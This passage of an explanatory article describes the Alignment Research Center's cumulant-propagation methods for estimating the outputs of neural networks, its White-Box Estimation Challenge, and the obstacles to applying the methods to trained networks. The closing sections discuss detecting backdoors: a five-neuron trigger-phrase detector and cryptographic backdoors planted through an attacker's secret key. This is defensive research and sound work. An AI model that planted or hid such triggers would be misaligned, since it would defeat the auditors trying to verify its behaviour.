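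The method has to stop at some order because the tables grow quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, but its table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries and its fourth-order table has 4.3 billion, although many of these are duplicates. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as a general pattern, in which a program alternates between carrying out one step exactly and applying a simplification that keeps the result manageable but introduces the error.

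### Results for random networks

A simplified estimate loses little accuracy in a wide network with random weights. Each neuron adds up many small, almost unrelated contributions, so its input is close to normally distributed and the higher-order cumulants are small. Wu and colleagues studied fully connected networks of this kind with normally distributed inputs, and estimated each network's average output from its own weights.

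For a network of width n and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes about n²/ε² operations to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs about n/ε². The result ignores constant factors, so it does not show how wide a network must be for the algorithm to be faster. It also applies only to fairly precise estimates, with ε² no larger than about 1/n², and to neurons with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. Wu and colleagues expect that further work could extend the proof to other neurons.

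The algorithms were tested on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion random runs to find the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, sampling needed around 1,000 times as many operations as the algorithms to reach the same error. With four hidden layers, it usually needed 10 to 100 times as many, and sometimes more than 100. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm, which tracks fourth-order cumulants, did worse than sampling.

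The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so an approximation that relies on small covariances becomes more accurate. A neuron's own variance does not shrink, and approximating it in the same way leaves an error at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculated the terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

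The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, even when they use fewer operations, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. Better code might fix this, but for now the practical advantage is smaller than the operation counts suggest.

Cumulant propagation also estimated rare events well. Wu and colleagues changed the network's final step so that it returned 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, the method's relative error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, or about two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event, and on average would do worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation remained more accurate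 than the other methods they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

This is much easier than finding a hidden trigger. The rare event was an unusually high value of a quantity whose distribution was close to a bell curve, so the common values were very informative about the rare ones. Activation extrapolation relies on the same assumption. A random network also has no mechanism that someone planted or that training created for a special case.

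Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, without running either on sampled inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than the usual method. Training on an estimate that includes the probability of a rare disaster could teach a network to avoid that disaster even if it never appeared in sampled inputs, which ordinary training cannot do. The estimate would have to remain accurate as the network learned.

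### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Center invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms in a contest that it runs with the competition platform AIcrowd, for more than $150,000 in prizes. Each program receives the weights of random ReLU networks and must predict the average output of every neuron under normally distributed inputs. Its score depends on its error in the final layer. Programs may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed limit on operations. Using fewer operations improves the score, but going below half the limit brings no further gain. The final ranking uses new networks, so a program cannot win by storing answers for the public ones.

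The networks in Phase 1, which opened in June, were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

Some of these methods replaced random inputs with chosen ones. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling, and an entrant can spread the directions more evenly than random sampling does. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses the same fixed set of inputs for every network, and the entry scored 4.2 times better than random sampling on the public networks. This approach uses the known distribution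 of the inputs and needs no explanation of how a particular network works.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is another participant's unofficial survey of the entrants' write-ups, made with help from a language model and reliant on public scores. It describes an entry by Team Puffi that never ran the network and summarised the fourth-order cumulants with a few numbers instead of a full table. At layer 32, this method's error was 77% lower than that of third-order cumulant propagation. It was also more accurate than the fourth-order version, with about a two-hundredth of the computation. Its error was still almost eight times that of running the same networks on well-chosen sample inputs.

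Depth is a problem because each layer inherits the errors of the one before. According to the survey, one entrant found that about 95% of the error at a typical step had come from the previous step. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most about

*c · (L/n)ᴷ,*

where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width, K the highest order of cumulant tracked, and c a constant that depends on K. This would explain why greater width can compensate for depth. jamesrahenry compared a simple propagation method with plain random sampling across different sizes and found such a pattern. At width 64, propagation lost its advantage before 24 layers, but at width 1,024 it kept it until at least 48. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about equal.

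The organisers therefore made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. This reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, so the conjectured limit for K = 3 falls by a factor of 512. The new budget again allows about 65,000 runs. Submissions close on 17 October 2026. The result should show whether propagation can beat the improved sampling methods when conditions favour it, but a win would be weak evidence that it can also do so on deep, narrow networks.

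Combining the approaches may work better than either alone. In another Team Puffi entry, a program ran the network on chosen inputs and also estimated the averages at layer 9 from the weights. The difference between the measured and estimated averages indicated how unrepresentative the chosen inputs were, and the program used it to correct the final result. This reduced the final error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval about 8 to 26%). The gain is modest, but it suggests that an estimate too inaccurate to replace sampling can still improve it.

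The Phase 1 results fit poorly with the matching sampling principle but do not refute it, because the principle concerns the best possible estimator and entrants had only a few weeks. The survey also does not establish what the best methods were. A final rescoring removed two leading entries whose accuracy no published technique could explain, and the entry that then ranked first had no published explanation either.

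### What trained networks would need

Training can create connections that the random-network method would miss. For example, a network could detect the earlier five-token trigger phrase using five neurons that each return 1 when the right token is in its place and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron that checks whether their sum exceeds 4.5. A random prompt matches the phrase with probability 10⁻²⁵, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the sum gives a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ of exceeding 4.5. Someone who knew what the neurons did could get the right answer by multiplying the five neurons' probabilities of returning 1.

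An estimator for trained networks would need information about which connections matter. The Alignment Research Center compares the task to a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Random networks are the first case, since training starts from random weights. The remaining step would be to update the information after each small change training makes to the weights. The Center has ideas for this, such as describing the weights as random draws from a more structured distribution, but no working method.

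The matching sampling principle also has a version for this situation, called "train and explain". Every training program would have an explaining program that follows the same random choices and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which the Alignment Research Center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

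Access to the training process could make it possible to detect deliberate backdoors. In Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, the secret key is one of the attacker's random choices, so an explaining program that followed those choices could include the key. An auditor who receives only the finished weights has no record of them. "Train and explain" would therefore be more useful to a developer examining its own training than to a customer who does not trust the supplier.

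There is still little evidence on trained networks. In 2025 the Center reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. Deep networks in which training changes every layer are harder, and language models have the further complications of attention and generating text over many steps. The Center considers even random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, much harder than the networks in its paper.

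Another obstacle is that cumulant propagation starts from a distribution with a known formula, and no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. The Center suggests using a generative model that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, and analysing it and the network as a single system. Like a sampled test, the estimate would then miss failures on any kind of request that the generator never produces.
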